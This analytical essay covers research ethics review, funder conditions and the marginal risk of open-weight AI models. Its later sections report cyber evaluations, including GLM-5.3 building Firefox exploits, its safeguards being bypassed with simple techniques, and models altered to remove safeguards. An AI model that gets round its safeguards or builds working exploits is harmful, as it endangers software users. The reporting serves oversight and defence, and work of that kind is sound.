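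In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found that only 32.9% of accepted papers included a statement after it became optional in 2021. In a random sample of 231 statements, 11% proposed a way to reduce harm, and 2.2%, or five, described one that the authors had already carried out. Another 14% mentioned malicious users, but their authors tended to write as if they could do nothing about them, like the deepfake developers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed. Other authors passed the responsibility to whoever applied the work, to the whole subfield or to future research. Liu and colleagues worry that writing such a statement may strengthen an author's belief that misuse is somebody else's responsibility.

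An ethics statement is weak evidence of whether researchers made their project safer. They could write a careless statement about a project they had already made safer, or a thoughtful one about a project they hadn't changed.

### What happened to flagged papers

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the research itself in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, even for rejected papers. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, of which reviewers had flagged 2,498 for ethics review. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

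The flagged papers included 1,857 that ICLR had rejected or their authors had withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues looked for later public versions of these, because authors who revise a paper after rejection no longer need to please the original reviewers. Authors often change a paper's title, so the team searched a database of scholarly work for variants of the title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. The search produced 6,618 candidates. The team kept the 601 best matches, read each pair and confirmed 446 as resubmissions.

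For each pair, the researchers found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. Suppose a reviewer objected that a dataset revealed people's identities. If the authors only added a paragraph admitting the risk, the researchers would count that as a change of wording. Removing the names would be a change of method, a category that covers data, models, tests and experimental design. Limiting who could download the dataset would be a change of procedure, which covers consent, access, release and oversight.

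| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Authors changed their methods or procedures in 76 cases, or 17%. Some added safety tests, for example, and others obtained consent or restricted access to their data. Four researchers coded the cases and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed, and changes in wording must sometimes have been hard to tell from changes in substance.

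The team read the full review histories of 25 varied cases to understand the authors' reasons. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores. Some of these concessions were missing from the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others discussed technical matters.

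The team also invited 25 authors to half-hour interviews, and three accepted. One said their revisions mostly added tables and metrics, and thought reviews served "mostly to filter out papers". Another called peer review "really about an editorial process". That author's team had cut the part reviewers criticised, but had also recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". Nishi and colleagues conclude that researchers change what they publish more readily than what they study or build.

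### What the 83% includes

That conclusion is plausible, but the 83% does not measure how researchers respond to warnings about misuse. Flags also cover fairness, privacy, consent and legal problems, and Nishi and colleagues don't break down the outcomes by type of concern. In 2023, reviewers flagged 395 papers in the NeurIPS main track and cited harmful applications or impact for only 76 of them, compared with 122 for fairness and 91 for privacy or security (NeurIPS, 2023). Authors may find it easier to remove names from a dataset than to make a model hard to misuse. They may also take a warning about weapons more seriously than one about a missing consent form.

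Some flags are mistaken. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked how the authors had presented the results. Two ethics specialists examined most of the flagged papers, and in about 35% of those cases both found no ethical issue. If the same share of the 446 ICLR flags were groundless, and none of the groundless ones led to a change, authors would have changed their research in about 26% of the cases with a real concern, compared with 17% of all flagged cases.

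Many of the 153 authors who mainly changed their wording may have done what their reviewers asked. Liu and colleagues read 96 reviews by NeurIPS ethics specialists, who recommended adding material to the paper in two-thirds of them and reducing the harm in only 27%. One specialist told a paper's authors that they didn't have to "fix" the problems but should be able to discuss them. Adding a paragraph about misuse doesn't make a model harder to misuse, but these reviews suggest that the problem lies partly in what reviewers ask for.

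The study also leaves out the papers on which flags may have had the most effect. The team could not trace a later version of 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may have abandoned a project because of the flag, but others may have lost interest or published under a title that the search missed. The team also did not follow the other 641 flagged papers, which ICLR presumably accepted. Reviewers have more influence when acceptance is within reach. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that they make specific ethical improvements, and it eventually gave all eight final acceptance.

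The conditions that ethics reviewers set can be modest. NAACL, a conference on language technology, sent about 150 papers to its ethics committee in 2021. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports that the conference accepted seven of them conditionally and later rejected one of those seven. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, most of the conditions involved clarifying how the authors had conducted research on human subjects. Those conditions had little to do with how people could use the finished tool.

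The 17% could also be an overestimate of the flags' effect. Researchers often add tests or improve a dataset between versions for their own reasons, and Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how often this happens.

Finally, norms may influence research mostly before anyone submits a paper. A researcher who expects questions about misuse may leave out a dangerous dataset from the start, so reviewers have nothing to flag. In the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, reviewers flagged 25% of submissions in 2022 but only 11% in 2023, which may be a sign of this. The organisers interpreted the fall as evidence that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but it could equally mean that reviewers had become less inclined to flag submissions. Studies of submitted papers can't show how many projects researchers redesigned beforehand or never began.

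### Habit or formality

Prunkl and colleagues hope that writing impact statements will gradually make thinking about consequences a normal part of research, though supporters don't expect each statement to redirect a project. Researchers understand the technical limits of their own work better than outsiders do, so they may notice a danger before a regulator. A large collection of statements can also show which risks researchers agree on and which they neglect. Prunkl and colleagues suggest that the practice could eventually produce a generation of researchers who choose their projects with society in mind.

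There is some evidence that ethics statements get researchers to consider impact, which is an early step towards changing what they build. In 2020, three-quarters of authors working in theory wrote something about impact even though they could have opted out. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 16% of respondents had sought outside help with their statement. Bengio and colleagues described ethics review at NeurIPS in 2021 as "educational, not prohibitive", and by that standard a better discussion in a paper is a success. Nishi and colleagues apply a stricter test: whether the research became safer. That is the right test for tools that others will download, but the NeurIPS organisers had not set it for themselves.

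Critics fear that researchers will learn to write acceptable ethics statements without changing what they build. Prunkl and colleagues warn that a separate statement can make ethics look like a formality to complete after the work is done. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that NeurIPS's long checklist leads researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy.

Computer security researchers have more experience of this, because their work often involves attacking real systems. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied the field's four leading conferences and interviewed 20 of its members. The share of papers that mention ethics had been growing for years before any of these conferences required every paper to discuss it, which fits the hopeful account. Hantke and colleagues caution that some of the growth may reflect an increase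 in research involving people, where ethical questions are hard to avoid.

USENIX Security, one of the four, then made an ethics section compulsory for 2025. It rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. A conference can therefore make authors write about ethics if it is willing to reject papers that don't. But several interviewees warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, with authors getting a language model to write the section. A model can now produce a competent paragraph about misuse in seconds, so reviewers can learn very little from one about whether the authors thought about the problem.

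### Earlier review and a record of past flags

Nishi and colleagues most want conferences to make authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would state in confidence what kind of concern had been raised, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics specialist could then reassess the concern. The ordinary reviewers would not see the old reviews or scores, so a past rejection would not prejudice them.

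Authors can often escape an ethics flag by luck. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. Reviewers flagged 23 papers in one set of reviews and 22 in the other, but only three papers in both, so 87% of the papers flagged in the first set were not flagged in the second. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees also made different acceptance decisions on 23% of the papers.

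Disclosure would also pass on mistaken flags, so the specialist would need to be free to dismiss them. NeurIPS already tells its ethics reviewers that they may conclude there is no ethical problem. A harder problem is that authors could avoid the rule by choosing a conference that hasn't adopted it, or by only posting the paper online. If they uploaded a model's weights with the first version, a second review would come too late to affect the release.

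Nishi and colleagues also propose that authors submit their plans for an ethics review before they send in the full paper. This timing matters a lot for dual use because developers have to filter data before training. But NeurIPS received more than 13,000 submissions in 2023, and reviewing a plan for each would be an enormous task. Many researchers also don't know at the start which conference they will choose. And reviewers can't learn from a plan about abilities the developer didn't expect, such as GLM-5.3's hacking skill.

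*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* suggests the easier step of requiring the statement when authors register their abstract, a week before the paper is due. This might produce better statements, but by then authors have usually collected their data and run their experiments. Universities and funders can step in much sooner. In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) argue for review before researchers settle on their data and models.

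Conferences could probably achieve more by focusing on a few risky releases than by asking every author for another paragraph on ethics. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers searched submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for work on generating faces and voices, and found papers that reviewers should have flagged but hadn't. They could search in the same way for models that design proteins or find software flaws. A specialist would then examine the planned release, and the conference could require a particular safeguard as a condition of acceptance, such as giving only approved researchers access to the weights. This would work only on authors who want the conference's approval.

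## What research funders can require and what they can pay for

A funder, unlike a conference or journal, reads the plan before the researchers have trained anything and can refuse to pay for the work. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) call funding "a rare moment of institutional leverage" at universities, where most AI research goes ahead without ethics approval.

Public funders have been slow to use this leverage against misuse. Prunkl and colleagues observe that large public funders ask about a project's impact using terms such as "public benefit", which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. In 2022 Congress told the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to consider ethical, social, safety and security risks when it judges proposals. Two years later the NSF was still asking researchers how to do this, according to Social Science Space's *NSF Seeks Input on Research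 Ethics* (2024).

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American universities have institutional review boards to protect the people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Boards therefore often decline to review projects that train a model on public data, whatever others might later do with the model. Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) agreed to release grants only to applicants who had completed the review.

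Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with the proposal. They first describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own project's design follows them. Bernstein and colleagues added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely.

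HAI judges the proposals on merit as usual and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two academics read each one, one from the applicant's broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see only the comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It clears some proposals at once and asks the other applicants to respond, by email or in a meeting, until it is satisfied. This exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

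In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Either the coaching worked or the panel was too lenient, and the published cases give some support to both explanations.

One team that wanted to sense people's stress at work had said only that it would take privacy seriously, so the panel asked for specific privacy features. After a meeting, the researchers explained how they would protect the data and promised to describe the privacy features and their importance in every paper from the project.

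Another team planned to build models for analysing satellite-style images of the Earth. The researchers admitted that an authoritarian state could use such models for mass surveillance, but argued that those states already had the means to build their own. The panel replied that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it, but cleared the project without asking the researchers to respond.

### What the researchers changed

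Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants. Of those who replied, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design. With so few replies, the true figure could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. Everyone who replied was willing to go through the review again.

In interviews, though, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, and just one of those changes concerned dual use. Six more said it was too early to tell but expected some effect. The biggest change was in an engineering project on buildings, whose team considered making privacy its main research question. Even a funder's review can come too late to change a project. Another researcher said the panel's comments might have led to changes if the team had not already collected its data.

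Some of the effect came before the panel read anything. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking up harmful uses of its own technology because it didn't want to be embarrassed by missing an obvious one. Another engineer said the later rounds felt like "busy work" and would not change the research.

The study had no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied to the programme because of the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. The figures are also self-reported, and nobody checked the finished tools.

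In a later letter to the NSF, Stanford HAI (2024), which runs the review, reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of HAI's projects, second only to bias, at 80%. The letter doesn't include the number of projects that changed as a result.

It describes one case involving software very similar to the drug-discovery software that Ekins and Urbina repurposed for harm. A team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to find poisons. The researchers promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The team then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and asked the panel for help.

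The panel had no ready answer either. David Magnus, one of its chairs, recalls in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers were asking how to prevent misuse "but had no idea of what to do". A group at Stanford has since written a framework for biomedical AI that recommends measures such as restricted access and sets out ways to stop a project whose risks outweigh its benefits. I think this is the review's most useful result so far, though it took a funder's question and several years to produce.

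### Europe's checklist

The European Union reviews far more proposals, and more formally. Applicants for research grants fill in an ethics self-assessment, a checklist whose categories include human participants, personal data and animals. Three categories are relevant here: dual use (which here means military use), whether the work has an exclusively civil focus, and misuse. At least two independent experts then screen most of the proposals the EU wants to fund, and serious cases get a deeper assessment. The experts can clear a project with or without conditions. Rejection on ethical grounds is very rare.

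*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers two of the EU's largest programmes from 2016 to 2019. Of 8,482 proposals in line for funding, 58% received conditional clearance. In those proposals, applicants identified about 8,000 ethical issues and ethics experts identified about 18,300. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering, where the experts found more than three times as many issues as the applicants.

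These figures overstate what applicants miss, because Buljan and colleagues left out the proposals that the experts had cleared without conditions. Most of the issues had nothing to do with misuse. Still, engineers seem to be poor judges of the risks in their own work, and a funder that relies on self-assessment alone will miss many of them.

One weakness is that many conditions fall due only after the grant agreement. This was true of 99.4% of the conditions on individual fellowships and 26% of those on European Research Council grants. The delay does little harm when the condition is to file a consent form, but a team required to filter its training data may have trained the model before anyone checks.

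Righetti and Boulanin add that the European Commission's guidance on the self-assessment covers AI, weaponisation and misuse only in general terms, and that few roboticists seem to know about it.

### American rules on dangerous biology

The United States has moved towards prohibition. Its 2024 policy on dual-use research set rules for federally funded experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. The policy encouraged but did not require universities to oversee computational models that could directly help someone design such a pathogen.

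In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on the safety of biological research. It told agencies to pause or review "dangerous gain-of-function" projects, which give a pathogen new properties such as the ability to spread more easily. It also told the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026.

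A new US policy bars federal agencies from funding seven kinds of gain-of-function research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the rules appear to cover every pathogen rather than a fixed list. Researchers who break them can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to start in mid-November. If the agencies kept to that timetable, it now applies to new grants.

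The policy has a large gap for AI tools. It applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computer-based research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy treats purely computational projects separately, and that the White House will set up a group to monitor developments in them. A funder would therefore have to stop a grantee from making a dangerous virus designed by a protein-design model, but apparently not from training the model and publishing it for others to use.

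The Stanford and European reviews can both address the model itself, but they rely on persuasion and conditions, and almost never on refusal.

Extending the American ban to models would be risky, given how it has worked for experiments. Agencies paused about 40 projects in 2025, and 虎嗅网 reports that these remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy is so uncertain in practice that it could prove too loose or too strict. Biologists have decades of experience judging which experiments are dangerous. Nobody has an equally good test for models, so a ban on funding "dangerous" ones would probably stop a lot of harmless work.

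### Paying for safeguards

A funder can also pay for safety work that nobody has a commercial reason to do. Özcan and colleagues class funders and investors with AI developers as "builders and enablers", who share responsibility for what gets built. One obvious candidate for a grant is the experiment missing from the research on data filtering, which requires training a second large model only for comparison. Another is independent attacks on tamper-resistant models, since the inventors of a defence have little incentive to fund attempts to break it.

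Maiwald and colleagues needed less than $80 of computing to undo the filter on their largest protein model. A funder could ask every team that plans to publish the weights of a potentially dangerous biology model to run the same kind of test first, and add the cost to the grant. The specialists' time would cost much more than the computing, but still little compared with a typical research grant. The team would then know how much protection its filter gave before deciding whether to publish.

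Governments have more to spend, and some already fund open models. The US Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative promotes open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to build on it by favouring secure, high-performing American open models when agencies buy AI. Whether such a programme works as a safeguard depends on its terms. If developers can get support without showing how their models behave after hostile fine-tuning, the programme will increase the supply of open models without ensuring that they are safe.

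Hedlin's main proposal includes a safety condition. The government would make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet if somebody makes it to a stated standard. It would publish objective criteria for performance and safety, and pay a fixed sum, only on delivery, to any American laboratory whose open-weight model met them. It would take no shares in the company. Hedlin thinks the commitment would need to be tens of billions of dollars. Some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because they give their main product away, and a guaranteed buyer would make investors more willing to back them.

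This plan is attractive because taxpayers don't pay for failures. But the safety criteria are hard to write, since nobody has settled how much tamper resistance is enough. If the government chose a published benchmark, laboratories would tune their defences to pass it. A better criterion would require independent attackers to finish testing the model before its weights went online. The model would pass if attackers with a realistic budget, using methods the laboratory hadn't been told about in advance, could not make it more dangerous than what is already available.

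Performance and safety requirements may also conflict. A weak model could easily pass the attack test, while a very capable one might fail. If no model met both requirements, the prize would go unclaimed at no cost to the government, and everyone would learn something important about open release. But officials who want to compete with China might relax the safety criteria to get a winner.

### Where conditions fail

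Conditions on public grants don't bind companies that build models with their own money, including the developers of nearly all the leading general-purpose models. The American policy on pathogens covers only federally supported research for now, though officials plan to explore rules for private work. The federal system for screening DNA orders has the same limit, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend it to people without federal grants. Bernstein and colleagues even rely on this limit when they answer worries about academic freedom by saying that researchers can look for money elsewhere.

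Funders' influence is seriously limited for chatbots but less so for biological models. Universities build most biological models, and many of them depend on grants. A few large funders acting together could set conditions on much of that work without a new law.

Reviewers often lack the expertise to say what a project should do differently. In Stanford's first year, panel members raised a new risk in 26 of the 35 small projects but suggested a specific way to reduce harm in only six. In its letter, HAI advises the NSF to recruit outside specialists for projects that need them, and to add one or two people to existing panels, which it thinks could take less time than a separate review. This seems workable, because most proposals carry little risk. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that having staff sort the proposals first could halve the number that academics have to read.

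Paperwork burdens a small group more than a large university with its own compliance office. Stanford's applicants accepted a statement of about a page, but nearly all of those interviewed said lack of time would keep them from doing much more. The median European Research Council grant in the study by Buljan and colleagues carried eight ethics requirements. A funder can limit the burden by asking for details only where a project involves dangerous data or a foreseeable dangerous ability, and by paying for the time needed to provide them.

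A funder loses much of its hold once it has made the last payment. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for a short update in each annual report, but those updates stop when the reports do. A promise to check everyone who asks for a model will lapse when there is no money to pay someone to do it. Funders do better to require steps that researchers finish during the grant, such as leaving certain data out or testing the model before release, and to hold back the final instalment until they have done so. The threat of losing future grants, as in the American policy, lasts longer, but it means little to a student who is about to leave research.

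Sahoo and colleagues want institutions to have a veto and funders to make grants conditional on enforceable safeguards. A few researchers in the Stanford interviews did change their plans, which suggests that review can have some effect without a veto. But in the satellite-imaging project, a panel identified a problem and let it pass.

Funders can't impose conditions on foreign laboratories that don't want their money. The new policy requires American agencies to refuse support for work with researchers in China, but those researchers can continue with Chinese funds. Paying for safeguards can reach further, because a good method can spread once it is published. A Chinese developer who would never accept an American funder's conditions might well use a better filter developed with an American grant. Hedlin compares sharing safer techniques with China to the way the United States shared nuclear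 safety technology with the Soviet Union.

### A trial of funding conditions

Several funders could test these approaches together. They would take projects that had passed merit review and planned to release an AI tool with some potential for misuse, and randomly assign them to four groups. The first group would receive grants on ordinary terms. The second would write a statement and get comments, as at Stanford. The third would have to meet conditions set by a specialist. The fourth would get the same specialist's advice and extra money for safety work, but would not have to follow the advice. The funders would exclude any project dangerous enough to need strict review in any case.

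When each team released its tool, assessors who didn't know which group the team was in would compare the release with the original plan. They would record whether the team had filtered its data, tested the model against tampering or restricted access, and whether the measure addressed the project's main danger. For open-weight models, they would also measure how much it cost to undo the safeguard. They would repeat the assessment two years after the grant ended, and count delays and abandoned projects as well as improvements.

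The trial would need about 100 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, from 17% to 34%, in the share of teams that adopt a substantial safeguard. This assumes that 17% of teams on ordinary terms would adopt one, which is the share of flagged ICLR papers whose authors changed their methods or procedures. Stanford took about four years to review 160 proposals, so one university could not run the trial alone. The two European programmes had more than 8,000 proposals in line for funding over a similar period, and the trial would need fewer than one in twenty of them to qualify.

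Comparing the last two groups would especially help small laboratories. If teams with extra money and advice did as well as teams under binding conditions, funders could drop much of the paperwork and spend the savings on safety tests.

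## How much harm does open release add, and what does restriction cost?

Anyone deciding whether to fund or publish a model needs an estimate of its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for making one. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. But one of its examples shows that the method can also produce results that count against openness.

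They first used it to check seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. One of the six was a discussion of hacking in a paper by Seger and colleagues, who want the most capable models kept closed. An incomplete study may still be right, but on its own it can't show that open models make the danger worse. Nor can it show that they are harmless, which people who cite the paper in defence of openness sometimes forget.

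### The six steps, applied to fake sexual images

Kapoor and colleagues analyze the threat of someone making a sexual picture of a real person without their consent.

1. Describe the threat and who is behind it. The culprits are usually individuals who know the victim, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram who also target public figures.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. People have long made such pictures with Photoshop. By 2020 a Telegram bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
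3. List the existing defences. Social networks can remove the pictures, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several platforms. Efforts within open-source projects to discourage this use are unlikely to be enough.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can fine-tune an open image model to draw one particular person, and once they share the result, a user needs no skill to run it. The developer of a closed image model can block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents with identifiable victims.
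5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so withdrawing them is hopeless. Acting against models tailored to make such images, and against the sites that spread the pictures, is feasible.
6. State the assumptions. Better safeguards on future models won't affect the ones already released, and abusers can move to small or encrypted platforms.

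They conclude that open models add considerably to this harm and that good defences are hard to find. This is still the clearest documented case of misuse of open models. But the evidence consists of incidents and large numbers of images, and doesn't include an estimate of how many victims there would have been if every image model had stayed closed.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that the method can't settle whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of release and what is lost by not releasing, and it can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet.

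### When small increases add up

Petropoulos and colleagues fear that each developer will compare its model only with the last one, in which case many small increases in risk could add up to a large one. For example, if each of ten releases raised the number of successful attacks by a hypothetical 5% over the previous level, each comparison would show an increase of only 5%, but attacks would have risen by 63% after the tenth release.

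In symbols, let *R*₀ be the risk before any of the releases and *R*ₙ the risk after the *n*th. The marginal risks add up to the whole change:

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) = *R*ₙ − *R*₀

A defender of the method can reply that the number of releases matters less than it seems. An attacker needs only one good model, so ten models that give the same help add little more harm than one. A developer also can't undo other people's releases, so its own decision affects only the last term in the sum.

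Both points are correct for a single company making a single decision, but they don't help a government, which has to care about the running total, *R*ₙ − *R*₀. The answer is to use two baselines, one that moves with each release and one that stays fixed at a chosen date. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows this because it permits comparisons with other baselines, including hypothetical ones. The British and American government institutes that test each leading model are the obvious candidates to keep the running total, and they already have much of the data for hacking.

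### Hacking: a gap of several months

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically. They knew of no criminals who had successfully used an open model for this, and ordinary tools already automated some of the search. But they said this judgment assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Open models have since become much better at hacking.

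The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well and comparing release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into.

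The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar result for the same model, GLM-5.2, finding that its hacking ability matched that of a closed model four months older and its overall ability matched that of one six months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a later Epoch AI estimate for the model's successor, GLM-5.3.

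| Test | Open model | Closed model or level it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| American government hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
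| Three newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights published November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

The last row is the most important. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the gap has broadly held while open models have become better at hacking, so the danger can grow even when the gap doesn't change. In June the best open model completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 and completed the attack once in ten attempts. By November its successor was level with a model of the class that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April.

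The finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 are level rests on few attempts. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one of the new attacks in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two, which is no real difference. Neither completed the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models have. The simulated networks also had no human defenders, so the results apply much less to a well-guarded company than to a weakly guarded one.

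Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

Defenders can use the gap in months between closed and open models to estimate how long they have to prepare, but the gap doesn't measure marginal risk. Even if a closed model could do the same work half a year earlier, an open model adds risk unless the closed one was equally available to criminals. Companies monitor how customers use their closed models and have restricted access to some of the best.

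### What GLM-5.3 did to Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, reports the most concrete test of how useful an open model is to an attacker. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix becomes public before most users receive it, and an attacker can study it to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry gave GLM-5.3 this task, and it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October.

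Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took no more than 48 hours. Before these models, the same work required a lot of time and expertise, or access to a restricted model. The whole project cost more than $100,000, partly because the team had to build a realistic test environment offline. A criminal would also have to do some of that preparation, but only once.

The team spent about the same amount again trying to attack Google's Chrome with GLM-5.3, but failed. The researchers draw no strong conclusion from this, since better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. They also make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. They told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that the most recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it.

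It is less clear how much of this danger came from publishing the weights. The researchers described their work as a security exercise, and none of the services that ran GLM-5.3 for them, including Z.AI's own, blocked it. If Z.AI had kept the weights private and offered only its own service, an attacker with the same cover story could apparently have done the same thing. This illustrates why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. But Z.AI can still tighten the filters on its own service, which it can't do for copies of the weights that others already have.

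Publication added more risk when compared with a well-guarded service. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and chose the tests, so the contrast may somewhat favor Claude. But the GLM-5.3 result fits with what Epoch AI saw, and with CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

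### Has anyone been harmed?

These are measurements of ability. The record of actual attacks is much harder to interpret.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued in early autumn that warnings about them were failing a fair test. GLM-5.3 had the abilities that had caused alarm in April, and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet he could find little public evidence that much had changed. He revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a wave of disclosures of serious software flaws, which some people called "Black October", and reports of more hacking. He largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He now expects an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software, and thinks he may have been wrong to describe it as "fine".

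Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. The Firefox attack, for example, works only if people visit the attacker's page. A rise in disclosed flaws is also ambiguous, because many of the people looking for flaws are defenders who intend to repair them. October's disclosures probably show partly that the danger had arrived and partly that the repair work was going well.

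But the lack of public evidence is weak reassurance. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that the advantage of open models to criminals is privacy. A gang can use one throughout an operation, from breaking in to spreading through the victim's network, without a company watching. If Saxe is right, the attacks in which open models matter most are the least likely to leave a record of the model's use. Investigators can learn from a company's logs that someone misused a closed model, but to detect misuse of a private copy, they have to find the attacker's machine.

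### Counting models without safeguards

Altered models are easier to count. Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

This count shows that removing safeguards is common, but not how many people use the altered models or what for. Some users are security researchers, and others want fiction or frank answers that the original would refuse. The same altered model can appear many times, compressed to different sizes, and many entries are models too weak to help with anything serious. The count also leaves out altered copies that people kept private.

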